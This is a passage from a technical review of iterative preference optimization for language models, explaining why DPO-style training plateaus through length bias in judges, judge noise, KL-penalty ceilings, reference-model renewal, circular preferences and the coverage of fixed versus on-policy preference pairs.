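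In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with plain iterative DPO reached a raw win rate of 57.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 by the third round, but its length-controlled win rate was 45.5 per cent. Its answers averaged about 5,600 characters, against about 2,000 for GPT-4. The length-regularised version scored 50.3 per cent raw and 50.5 per cent length-controlled, so plain iterative DPO appears to be 7 points ahead on the raw score but is 5 points behind after length control.

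Yet both versions still scored far above a single round of DPO, which had a length-controlled score of 29.6, so length does not explain most of the gain from iterating. Training for more epochs on the first round's pairs brought no significant improvement. The later gains therefore came from new pairs, and the plateau on the fixed set was probably real.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, separated the effect of the answers' source from the effect of the number of training rounds. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on 60,000 pairs, once with answers from other models and once with its own, and ranked both sets with the same reward model. They also report results for two iteratively trained versions of the same model. One is a published Snorkel AI checkpoint trained with DPO, and the other was trained with AIPO, their own loss.

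| Training of Mistral-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average length, characters | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, other models' answers | 16.4 | 20.8 | 1,623 | 13.6 |
| DPO, its own answers | 25.2 | 23.7 | 2,198 | 17.6 |
| Iterative DPO (Snorkel AI) | 30.2 | 26.4 | 2,736 | 20.7 |
| Iterative AIPO | 37.8 | 29.6 | 2,423 | 22.2 |

Switching to the model's own answers added 8.8 points to the raw AlpacaEval score but only 2.9 to the length-controlled score. By that correction, about two-thirds of the apparent benefit was due to length. The Arena-Hard score, which was not corrected for length here, rose by 4.0 points.

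Shen and colleagues suspect that the DPO loss contributes. A model's own answers resemble one another more than answers from different models do (an average similarity of 0.86 against 0.64), and training the policy to separate near-identical answers may produce excessively large updates. AIPO gives more weight to pairs on which the reference model and the reward model agree, and adds a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. In the table, AIPO scores higher than iterative DPO and gives shorter answers. However, Shen and colleagues reported the round with the best Arena-Hard score, which favours their method on that benchmark and doesn't show what happened in later rounds.

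Length control can also correct too much, since some questions deserve a longer answer. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* gives the example of Starling Beta, a model trained with PPO. Its answers grew longer, but it also climbed ten places on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. Another check is to compare answers of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured gains from static DPO of 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points when the opponents' answers were of similar length.

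Newer judges may be less susceptible to length bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench answers and found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. They contrast this with the large effects found in work from 2023. However, their test used one set of instructions and ordinary answers. A policy trained for several rounds against a reward model may produce kinds of padding that ordinary answers rarely contain. Most of the iterative studies also used older judges, so their raw scores still need to be corrected for length.

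### When accuracy rises and other abilities fall

Tasks with checkable answers don't need a judge, but a single accuracy figure can still be misleading. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four tasks: common-sense questions, GSM8K, MATH and short Python programs. The first round was supervised fine-tuning. In each later round, they sampled 50 answers per question from the model and used DPO to train it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

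Accuracy with one answer per question generally rose, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. The best round of iterative DPO beat the first round by 3.7 to 8.4 points on the common-sense questions, 4.6 to 9.2 on GSM8K, 1.8 to 4.6 on the programming problems and only 0.4 to 1.4 on MATH.

To find out what had changed, Wu and colleagues took Mistral-7B and measured the diversity of 50 sampled answers per question in three ways:

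- the share of word sequences, from one to five words long, that were unique
- one minus the average similarity in meaning between answers
- for mathematics, the share of equations that were unique

All three fell over the rounds, for correct and incorrect answers alike. The first-round model could also solve nearly all the "gained" problems when given up to 64 attempts. Wu and colleagues conclude that training mostly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce. They call the combination of higher accuracy and weaker abilities elsewhere "self-improvement reversal".

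Wu and colleagues' evidence on unfamiliar problems is less clear. They trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems from MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Iterative supervised fine-tuning reduced overall accuracy on these problems, but iterative DPO increased it. The objection to DPO is that it widened the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels, measured as a proportion of accuracy on the easiest. Wu and colleagues infer that the model had improved on simple problems at the expense of hard ones.

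But disparity can grow while accuracy rises at both levels. If accuracy rose from 60 to 70 per cent on the easiest problems and from 15 to 16 per cent on the hardest, disparity would rise from 0.75 to 0.77. Greater disparity therefore shows that the easiest problems benefited more, not that accuracy fell on the hardest. When Llama-2-70B was trained on GSM8K by alternating supervised fine-tuning with DPO, it also lost diversity but improved on MATH. The fall in diversity is therefore better established than a general fall in performance on unfamiliar problems.

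### Do scores level off together?

Scores on different tests often level off at different times, which would be unexpected if a plateau reflected a general limit of the model. Gains for Rashidinejad and Tian's DPO baseline slowed a round earlier on AlpacaEval 2 than on Arena-Hard, and Nan and colleagues' INPO run was flat by one judge's scores while still improving by another's.

Results differed much more across benchmarks for the length-regularised iterative run. Compared with a single round of DPO, it scored 21 points higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and rose from 6.50 to 7.02 on MT-Bench, but slipped from 22.1 to 20.7 on Arena-Hard. GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.7 to 65.8 per cent in the same study. The run therefore shows a large improvement, a stall or a loss, depending on the benchmark. AIPO's results also differed by benchmark, though less. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it beat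 SPPO by 7.4 length-controlled points on AlpacaEval 2, but the two were about level on Arena-Hard, at 33.8 and 34.0.

Given such results, one chat benchmark is not enough to conclude that a model has stopped improving. But they don't show that the slowdown is an artefact of the benchmarks. Pang and colleagues' GSM8K scores and most of Cho and colleagues' tests involved no preference for style or length, and both runs still levelled off within four rounds.

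### How repeatable are the judges?

A judge's scores vary even when the answers stay the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts three times on one day, with the randomness setting at zero. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Between runs, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2 per cent of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. The remaining difference still moved the model being scored between 7th and 11th place out of 28.

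The third-round gains in the iterative studies are often small enough to come from the judge alone. In Rashidinejad and Tian's run, this could explain DPO's third-round gain of 1.0 point on Arena-Hard, but not the 14.8 points it gained over the first two rounds.

Repeating the judgments helps with this kind of error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 14 per cent of verdicts changed on average and that it took 11 trials per question to match the consensus verdict 95 per cent of the time. But repetition can't make up for a limited set of prompts. Ayyagari had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the answers of ten models ten times, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Even so, four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs in the rankings were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because the benchmarks have too few prompts.

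Repetition also does not remove a bias that is the same every time. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were highly consistent between runs but strongly influenced by which answer came first. Replacing the judge can expose such problems. When Ayyagari checked 15 expected orderings of models, 12 held in every run with Gemini, but only 8 held with every judge that evaluated them.

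### What a convincing test needs

Training has plateaued if any remaining gain is smaller than some stated amount. Showing this requires a test precise enough to rule out larger gains, since an imprecise test could miss them.

Measuring a gain precisely requires several training runs with different random seeds, because the seed changes the sampled answers and the order of the data. Re-running the judge can't reveal this variation. INPO's third-round Arena-Hard scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across three runs. If the second round varied as much and the rounds were independent, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a true gain of 2 points could easily be mistaken for noise. Twelve runs per round would halve the standard error. Testing each run's successive checkpoints on the same prompts should reduce it further, because differences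 in prompt difficulty would partly cancel.

The runs should also continue well past the third round, with fresh prompts and the same amount of data in each round, so that a shortage of new questions isn't mistaken for a limit of the method. Researchers should report every round. If they must choose a best checkpoint, they should use prompts that don't count towards the final score. Nan and colleagues came close to this standard, with three seeds and two judges, but they continued only one run to round six.

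Studies that use chat benchmarks should report the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average response length for each round. The judge should be a model that neither labelled the training pairs nor helped to select the checkpoint, preferably one from a different model family. A second judge would show whether the result depends on the choice of judge. Studies should also include a test with checkable answers.

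A benchmark can show that a method has levelled off only if it can measure improvement beyond the supposed plateau. The simplest check is to score a stronger model with the same judge and opponent. On Arena-Hard, Shen and colleagues' version of Mistral Large scored 81.6 and their Llama-3-8B model scored 33.8, so a plateau in the thirties would not be the benchmark's ceiling.

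## How much of the plateau follows from the training objective?

Some levelling-off follows from the training objective and would occur even with perfect labels and unlimited data. If the reference model stays fixed, the KL penalty limits the score the model can reach. If the developer updates the reference model each round, that limit rises, but the gains shrink as the probability of a good answer approaches 1. Both effects also apply to online reinforcement learning that uses the same penalty. But a developer can raise the limit by weakening the penalty, so the objective alone is unlikely to explain why a run stalls at a low score.

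### The ceiling under a fixed reference model

Written out for a single prompt, the objective is:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find the best policy, take the reference model's distribution, multiply each answer's probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

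Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximises the objective, and once training reaches it, further training cannot increase the objective.

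Suppose a model has two possible answers to a prompt and gives the good one with probability 0.2. The good answer's reward exceeds the bad one's by 1, and the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is 0.5. The odds of the good answer start at 1 to 4. Training multiplies them by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.39, which gives 1.85 to 1 and a probability of 0.649. The trained model still gives the bad answer 35 per cent of the time, because moving further from the reference model would increase the penalty by more than it increased the reward. More pairs or training steps won't change this optimum, but lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the optimal probability of the good answer to 0.9998.

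"Perfect labels" here means labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which a labeller prefers the good answer only 73 per cent of the time when the reward gap is 1. If the labeller prefers it every time, the gap that DPO fits has no limit, and the ceiling disappears because the loss keeps falling as the policy makes the good answer more likely relative to the other. Labels from a reward model that always ranks the same two answers the same way have this effect, so many of the DPO runs described above probably stopped for other reasons, such as the end of the data or a falling learning rate. Methods that maximise the reward directly, such as PPO, still have the ceiling as long as they keep the penalty and a fixed reference model.

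### What renewing the reference model changes

If the latest policy becomes the new reference model, the second round starts from a distribution that the first has already shifted:

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_T \propto \pi_0\, e^{Tr/\beta}$$

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives this for DPO in three stages of increasing difficulty. If the reward differs between stages, the rewards add up in the exponent.

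| Round | Probability of the good answer, fixed reference | Probability of the good answer, renewed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| 2 | 0.649 | 0.932 |
| 3 | 0.649 | 0.990 |
| 4 | 0.649 | 0.999 |

With renewal, the gains are 0.45, 0.28, 0.06 and 0.01. They shrink much as Pang and colleagues' gains on GSM8K did, even though every label is correct and every round fully achieves its objective.

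In this example each round multiplies the odds by the same factor, whereas Pang and colleagues' gains shrank even after conversion to log-odds. Averaging a benchmark over many prompts can hide the constant factor. Suppose half the prompts behave like the example and the model has no good answer to the other half. The average score then goes from 10 per cent to 32, 47 and 49.5, and its gains in log-odds are 1.46, 0.60 and 0.12. The score flattens near 50 per cent because the model has no good answers to promote on the second half of the prompts. So an objective that is working as intended can still produce a plateau well below 100 per cent, even after conversion to log-odds.

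The formula also implies that three rounds with $\beta$ at 0.5 have the same optimum as one round with $\beta$ at about 0.17. If training always reached its optimum, weakening the penalty would work just as well as renewing the reference model. Any advantage of renewal must therefore come from making the optimum easier to reach.

### Why a weak penalty can stall

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes that case for online training. The paper studies REINFORCE, the basic method on which PPO and GRPO build. REINFORCE samples answers from the current policy and makes each more probable in proportion to its reward. The paper measures a model's coverage by the average number of attempts the model needs to produce a best answer.

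In one constructed example, the starting model needs at most six attempts at a single prompt, yet REINFORCE takes a number of steps that grows exponentially as the target approaches the maximum reward. Early in training, the average reward rises while the probability of the best answer falls, so the policy must be moving towards answers that are better than average but not the best. Once the best answer has become extremely rare, it contributes almost nothing to the updates, and progress nearly stops. This happens even with exact gradients, so no amount of sampling would prevent it. It can't happen in the two-answer example, where any rise in reward has to come from the good answer.

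A penalty tied to the starting model doesn't help. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, but a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the probability of the best answer has fallen almost to zero. Regularly resetting the reference model to the current policy allows a strong penalty. Each round then makes a small improvement, and the improvements accumulate. In a simulation of a similar case, reward under a fixed reference model stayed flat for a long stretch before rising again. With a reset every 100 steps, reward reached its maximum sooner.

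Huang and colleagues show that if each round reaches its optimum exactly, the gap to the maximum reward after $t$ rounds is at most $\beta \log C / t$, where $C$ is the starting model's coverage. In the two-answer example $C$ is 5, so the bound is 0.80 after one round and 0.27 after three, while the actual gaps are 0.35 and 0.01. This bound already allows for diminishing returns, since half of its total decrease after the first round comes in the second.

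The guarantee still holds when each round has a small error, but the allowed error shrinks as the number of rounds grows. With $C$ at 5, the proof allows each round to miss its target by a KL divergence of about 0.00017 in a three-round run and 0.00001 in a ten-round run. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real runs may do well without meeting it. The shrinking tolerance still shows why renewal is risky, since each round builds on the mistakes of the previous one. This may have happened in Fu and Xue's runs with swapped labels.

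The stall is a constructed case, and the proof that renewed versions of PPO avoid it assumes a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. Even with these limits, the theory shows that fresh answers and a fresh reference model solve different problems. REINFORCE can stall even with fresh answers at every step, which is as online as training can be. Huang and colleagues also extend their analysis to a renewed version that samples new answers at every step, and the strong penalty towards a recent policy remains essential there.

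### Answers the model almost never gives

The optimum multiplies each starting probability by a factor, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Kang (2026) proves this in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, and also proves that if all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, one round changes an answer's probability by a factor of at most $e^{2B/\beta}$. With $B$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.5, that factor is about 55.

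Language models normally give every sequence of tokens some probability, so the practical problem is that good answers can be very rare. If the good answer in the two-answer example starts at one in a million and the reference model is renewed each round, its ideal probability is 0.0004 after three rounds, 0.14 after six and 0.55 after seven. A benchmark would show no improvement for several rounds and then a sudden rise, so a run that ended at round three would look like a plateau.

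Real training might never reach the sudden improvement. The formula assumes that the labels reveal the reward of every answer. A developer who samples eight answers per prompt has about an eight in a million chance of seeing the rare good one, and if it never appears in a pair, the labels give no evidence that it is good. Unlimited data would solve the problem in principle, but collecting enough samples is impractical. Online training doesn't remove the problem, because it also samples from the current policy.

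A neural network can do somewhat better than the formula suggests because its answers share parameters. Raising the probability of one careful proof can make careful proofs more likely on other prompts, including proofs the model has never sampled. The size of this effect has to be measured, and it is central to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Wu and colleagues found that training mostly selected answers the model could already produce, which is what we would expect from reweighting alone.

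### Can training level off because it has succeeded?

A flat curve may also mean that the learner has found the best answers. Kang proves a result of this kind for "greedy" training, which follows the current reward estimate without deliberately exploring. In each round, the policy writes answers, a labeller compares them, and the learner refits its reward estimate to all the comparisons so far. The loss in each round is the reward given up by choosing the answer that this estimate ranks highest instead of the truly best one. The expected total loss stays below a fixed number, however long training continues, and the same holds for online DPO. The expected loss per round must therefore shrink toward zero, so the answers ranked highest eventually earn, on average, almost as much reward as the best ones.

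The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward is among the functions that the learner can fit.
- Those functions are bounded and form a suitably limited (compact) set.
- Each prompt has a single best answer, ahead of every alternative by at least some minimum margin. This must hold for every reward function that the learner considers, as well as for the true one.
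- The learner finds the best fit exactly in every round.

The margin is hard to accept for open-ended requests, where many answers may be about equally good. It is more plausible for a choice among a few distinct candidates, as in Kang's simulation, where the learner chose among six actions and received one comparison per round. On average over 50 runs, the learner had almost stopped making mistakes well before round 100.

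The theorem doesn't predict that real training will level off by the third round. Its bound contains a factor of $e^{8B/\beta}$, which is about 9 million when $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, before any other constants. The bound is therefore compatible with Nan and colleagues' exponential worst case.

Kang's measure also differs from what benchmarks usually measure. It can show no further loss once the reward has been learned, even if the policy's answers still have plenty of room to improve. In the two-answer example, the learner may discover almost at once that the good answer is better, but a policy with a fixed reference model would still give the bad answer 35 per cent of the time. If the good answer had started at a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the optimal policy would give it with a probability of only 0.28, so even a user who always took the model's most probable answer would get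 the bad one.

The theorem doesn't favour online training either. For a fixed set of comparisons between the reference model's own answers, Kang shows that the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. This bound also lacks the large factor in the online bound, which arises because the policy may come to sample informative answers less often than the reference model did. Under these assumptions, static data is enough to identify the best answer, and any advantage of online training would have to come from cases that violate them.

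### Circular preferences

The results so far assume that each answer has one quality score. When preferences are circular (A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), there is no best answer, and iterative training may never settle. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves this for IPO, which rewards an answer for its chance of beating the answers it is compared with. When the comparison answers come from the current policy, the reward changes as the policy changes.

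Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 per cent of the time. Let $\beta$ be 0.5, and let the latest policy both generate the answers and serve as the reference model. If the initial model gives A 60 per cent of the time, and B and C 20 per cent each, the exact update produces the following cycle.

| Round | A, % | B, % | C, % | Win rate against a model that always answers B, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
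| 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 66 |
| 3 | 40 | 9 | 50 | 46 |
| 6 | 11 | 18 | 71 | 26 |
| 9 | 4 | 59 | 36 | 37 |
| 12 | 12 | 81 | 7 | 52 |
| 15 | 54 | 45 | 2 | 71 |

When A is common, C wins most often, so training makes C more common. B then wins most often and becomes common in turn, which lets A return. The win rate against a fixed opponent falls and recovers even though the labeller's preferences never change. The run could look like a decline or an improvement, depending on when the developer stopped it.

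Chen and colleagues show that a small departure from an even split grows into oscillation whenever

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

Here $\alpha$ is the extent to which the reference model follows the latest policy, $\lambda$ is the share of answers that come from that policy, and $a$ is the preferred answer's winning probability minus one half. With a fully renewed reference model, $\alpha$ is 1, so any circularity is enough to cause cycling. With a fixed reference model and the example's other settings, another of their theorems guarantees that the policy settles on a single mixture. A fixed reference model therefore protects against cycling but also imposes the ceiling. Chen and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO.

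Chen and colleagues also applied the update to preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers on several qualities. Of the cases they kept, 118 were circular and 4,924 had a strongly consistent order. In the circular cases, the policy oscillated more when the reference model followed it more closely. They calculated these results on sets of four answers and did not train a language model. They also randomly selected which quality to use when comparing each pair, which can itself create circular preferences, so the counts are a poor guide to how often real preferences are circular.

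Cycling probably didn't cause most of the declines in the iterative runs described above. A reward model that gives each answer one score can't produce circular preferences, and neither can a test of correctness. Circular preferences are more likely when a judge compares two answers directly, or when the votes come from people who care about different things.

In the consistent cases, fully renewing the reference model instead drives the policy towards giving only its top-ranked answer. In the two-answer example, the rise in the good answer's probability from 0.649 to 0.990 is the start of this process. Concentrating on one answer helps when that answer is right and variety has no value, but it leaves later rounds with fewer different answers to compare. Partly renewing the reference model slows the process and again limits how high the probability can rise. If the reference is an equal geometric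 mixture of the latest policy and the original model, the good answer's probability in the example levels off at 0.932.

### Continuing from the last model or restarting

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether quirks accumulate in actual language models trained on their own answers. They used DPO to give Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. In each later cycle, the preferred answers came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected ones from the original model. Each cycle used between 40 and 160 pairs, and GPT-4o mini scored the strength of the trait on 12 test prompts.

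In one version, each cycle continued from the previous model and used it as the reference. Optimism and mysticism grew stronger over the cycles and in some runs reached an extreme. Cynicism about human nature grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew. In the other version, each cycle restarted from the original model and used that as the reference, so only the answers carried anything from one cycle to the next. The traits mostly stayed level. The exception used a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs in each cycle, but its score still stopped rising after the second cycle.

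The formulas predict this pattern, in which gains accumulate when the reference model is updated and reach a ceiling when it stays fixed. But continuing from the last model also keeps the earlier parameter changes and adds to the total number of updates. Roe and colleagues did not run a version that continued from the last model but kept the original reference, which would have shown how much the reference model contributes.

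Their results also complicate the prediction that renewal makes a policy narrower. The number of plausible next words at each point rose in the runs where optimism grew, and dropped only in the three runs whose answers became much less coherent.

The experiment measured traits rather than quality. The labels always favoured the more recent model's answer, and no labeller judged whether it was better. Continued training can thus keep moving a model in a consistent direction for several cycles after restarted training has levelled off, but the labels alone determine that direction. In one of the mystical runs, the sentences had shrunk to short, repetitive fragments by the fourth cycle, yet the judge still rated the answers as fairly coherent.

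## What do fixed pairs and fixed prompts leave unlearned?

A policy learns less from a fixed set of pairs as training goes on, because it learns to order them correctly and stops writing answers like the ones they contain. Sampling new pairs from the current policy solves both problems, but only while its answers to a prompt still differ in quality. Once the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on a prompt, more sampling gives the labeller almost nothing to compare, so a fixed set of prompts limits iterative and online training too.

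### How a pair loses its influence

The DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\rho)$, where the margin $\rho$ is the gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers, or $\beta$ times the difference between their log-ratios. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\rho)$ with respect to $\rho$ is $-(1-\sigma(\rho))$, which equals $-\sigma(-\rho)$. A step of gradient descent therefore moves the parameters in the direction

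$$\beta\,\sigma(-\rho)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

The bracketed term favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, and $\sigma(-\rho)$ is the pair's weight. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin $\rho$ is 0. It falls to 0.119 at a margin of 2 and to 0.007, about a seventy-fifth of its starting value, at a margin of 5.

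Long answers reach such margins after small changes to each token's probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a gap of 20 between the two log-ratios. If both answers have 200 tokens, the gap reaches 20 when each token of the preferred answer becomes about 5 per cent more likely and each token of the rejected answer about 5 per cent less likely.

The usual optimisers rescale the gradient, so training does not slow down by the same factor, but the relative weight of the pairs changes. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly keep a weight near 1, and some of these may be mislabelled. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, it agreed with the label on only 70 to 80 per cent of the pairs. Suppose a policy comes to rank pairs as the reward model does, with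 a margin of 2 on the three-quarters where the reward model agrees with the label and −2 on the rest. The disputed quarter then supplies 71 per cent of the total weight. The reward model will be wrong about some of these pairs, and others will be near-ties, but late in training a fixed set pushes the policy mainly towards the labels that fit its own ranking worst.

The gain from static training also depends heavily on the preference dataset. With the same training settings, DPO raised a Llama-3.1-8B model's average over 14 benchmarks by 3.9 points when trained on the best of five datasets, and by less than half a point on the worst two. Training on a selection of pairs from all five, 30 per cent smaller than the best single dataset, gave even higher scores on key benchmarks. A low final score on one dataset is therefore poor evidence that DPO itself can go no further.

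If well-ordered pairs teach the policy little, labelling pairs that it barely separates should help. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a Llama-3-8B model that had already been through one pass of static DPO. The model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions, which gives 28 possible pairs per instruction. A reward model then labelled one pair per instruction, chosen for the smallest implicit margin, for the largest, or at random. Small-margin pairs led to the highest win rates and large-margin pairs to the lowest. When Yang and colleagues instead ranked pairs across the whole collection, adding the 5,000 with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the model worse.

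The weight in the DPO gradient explains only part of this. The labels matched the policy's ordering on 61 to 63 per cent of the large-margin pairs. The rest, more than a third, had labels that contradicted it and so received a high weight. Those pairs still changed the policy, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to them.

Over several rounds, the small-margin strategy kept improving the model, while random pairs brought little or no further gain. Generating new answers therefore does not guarantee progress if the pairs drawn from them are uninformative.

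### When both answers become less likely

For a given pair of answers, the DPO loss depends only on how probable the model makes the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss falls by the same amount whether the preferred answer becomes ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, or the preferred answer becomes a tenth as probable and the rejected one a thousandth as probable.

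Ordinary gradient descent can produce the second outcome. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step on the pair changes them in proportion to

$$\Delta \log\pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log\pi(y_l) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

The difference between the two changes is $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows and the loss falls. But the preferred answer loses probability whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. This can happen when the rejected answer has the larger gradient and the two answers share much of their wording, which makes their gradients point in similar directions. For example, with a single parameter and gradients of 1 for the preferred answer and 2 for the rejected one, their log-probabilities change by −1 and −2 units.

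Probabilities must sum to one, so whatever both answers lose goes to answers outside the pair. The two outcomes in this example have the same DPO loss:

| Answer | Before training, % | Outcome A, % | Outcome B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Rejected | 5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| All others | 90 | 49.5 | 99.495 |

The other answers might be better than both or might be gibberish. If they appear in no pair, the labels give no information about them, and how their probability changes depends on how the network generalises. In outcome B, nearly all the probability could go to a single answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts. The KL divergence from the reference model would then be about 13.7, but the DPO loss would be the same. Although DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty, on fixed pairs it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference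 model only at the answers in those pairs.

Online training would expose the strange answer almost at once, because the policy would keep writing it. PPO's penalty would then rise, and in online DPO the labeller would see the answer in new pairs and could reject it. A static method would be equally safe only if its pairs represented every answer that training might promote, whereas an online method with a penalty needs reliable labels only for answers the policy can reach under that penalty. This weaker coverage requirement is a theoretical reason to expect online methods to do better, even when static and online methods aim at the same optimum.

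Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed the fall in probability in practice in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used IPO, which pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of letting it grow without limit. As the static policy's accuracy at ordering the pairs rose from chance to between 60 and 70 per cent, the preferred answers in the dataset became less likely, and this fall was largest in the static runs.

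Some of that fall is unsurprising, since supervised fine-tuning had already trained the starting model on both answers of every pair for three or four passes. Nor does the fall by itself mean that training failed, because the static policies did improve at first, so some of the lost probability must have gone to better answers outside the data. POWER-DL and AIPO, two of the DPO variants described earlier, limit the fall with a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. But Tang and colleagues point out that when both answers are poor, such a term trains the policy to imitate a poor answer.

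### Why fresh pairs can teach more

As the policy improves, the old pairs also become less relevant, because a choice between two clumsy summaries reveals little about which of two good summaries is better. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) formalises this intuition in a theorem about how many pairs each regime needs.

Their model describes every answer by a list of features $\phi$ and lets the policy multiply the reference model's probabilities by $e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$, up to normalisation. Learning means finding the parameters $\theta^*$ of the best policy under the KL penalty. A pair is informative only about features in which its two answers differ. So Kim and colleagues define coverage as the smallest number $C$ for which, in every direction of feature space, the target policy's answers vary at most $C$ times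 as much as the sampled answers do. A large $C$ means poor coverage: the target policy's answers differ in ways that the sampled answers rarely show. (Huang and colleagues' coverage, which counts attempts, is a different quantity.)

In static training, all $n$ pairs come from the reference model. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can then reduce the worst-case error in $\theta$ faster than $\sqrt{C/n}$, so halving that error takes four times as many pairs.

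In their on-policy version, the latest policy writes $n$ new pairs before each round, and DPO trains on those pairs alone, with the original reference model. If $n$ exceeds a threshold proportional to $C$, the first round brings the policy closer to the target. Coverage is better there, so the next $n$ pairs are more informative and bring it closer still. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. After $K$ rounds, leaving out logarithms and factors such as the number of features, the error satisfies

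$$\|\theta_K - \theta^*\|^2 \lesssim \max\left(\frac{R^2}{n},\; R^2\eta^{2K}\right)$$

where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the start and $\eta$, which is below 1, is the factor by which each round shrinks the error.

Static training needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, while the on-policy version needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. If $R$ is 5, $C$ is 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and we ignore the constants, static training needs a million pairs and the on-policy version needs about 40,000, spread over four rounds.

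The static bound keeps falling as pairs are added, so it predicts slow but continued progress unless the supply of pairs runs out. The on-policy bound levels off because each round uses only its own batch. Once $\eta^{2K}$ drops below $1/n$, further rounds of the same size no longer improve the guarantee. With 10,000 pairs per round and a tenfold reduction in error each time, that happens after two rounds. The measured curves look similar, but an upper bound can't prove that a real run must stop improving where the guarantee does.

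Larger batches would lower that floor. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, extra pairs help most early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters. Yang and colleagues' experiments support adding pairs early. For a given labelling budget, using more of it in the early rounds worked better than saving more for later.

The theorem's target is the optimum under a fixed reference model, so fresh pairs bring the policy to that optimum sooner but don't raise it. The theorem also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that each round finds the best fit to its pairs. It doesn't rule out every fixed dataset. Kim and colleagues prove that two rounds are enough, however poor the initial coverage, if half of each batch comes from a distribution chosen in advance to vary as many features as possible. Finding that distribution isn't feasible for text, because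 it requires optimising over the features of every possible answer.

Kang's exponential bound for static comparisons is compatible with this. Kang assumes a clear best answer and counts only mistakes in identifying it, whereas Kim and colleagues measure the error in the whole policy.

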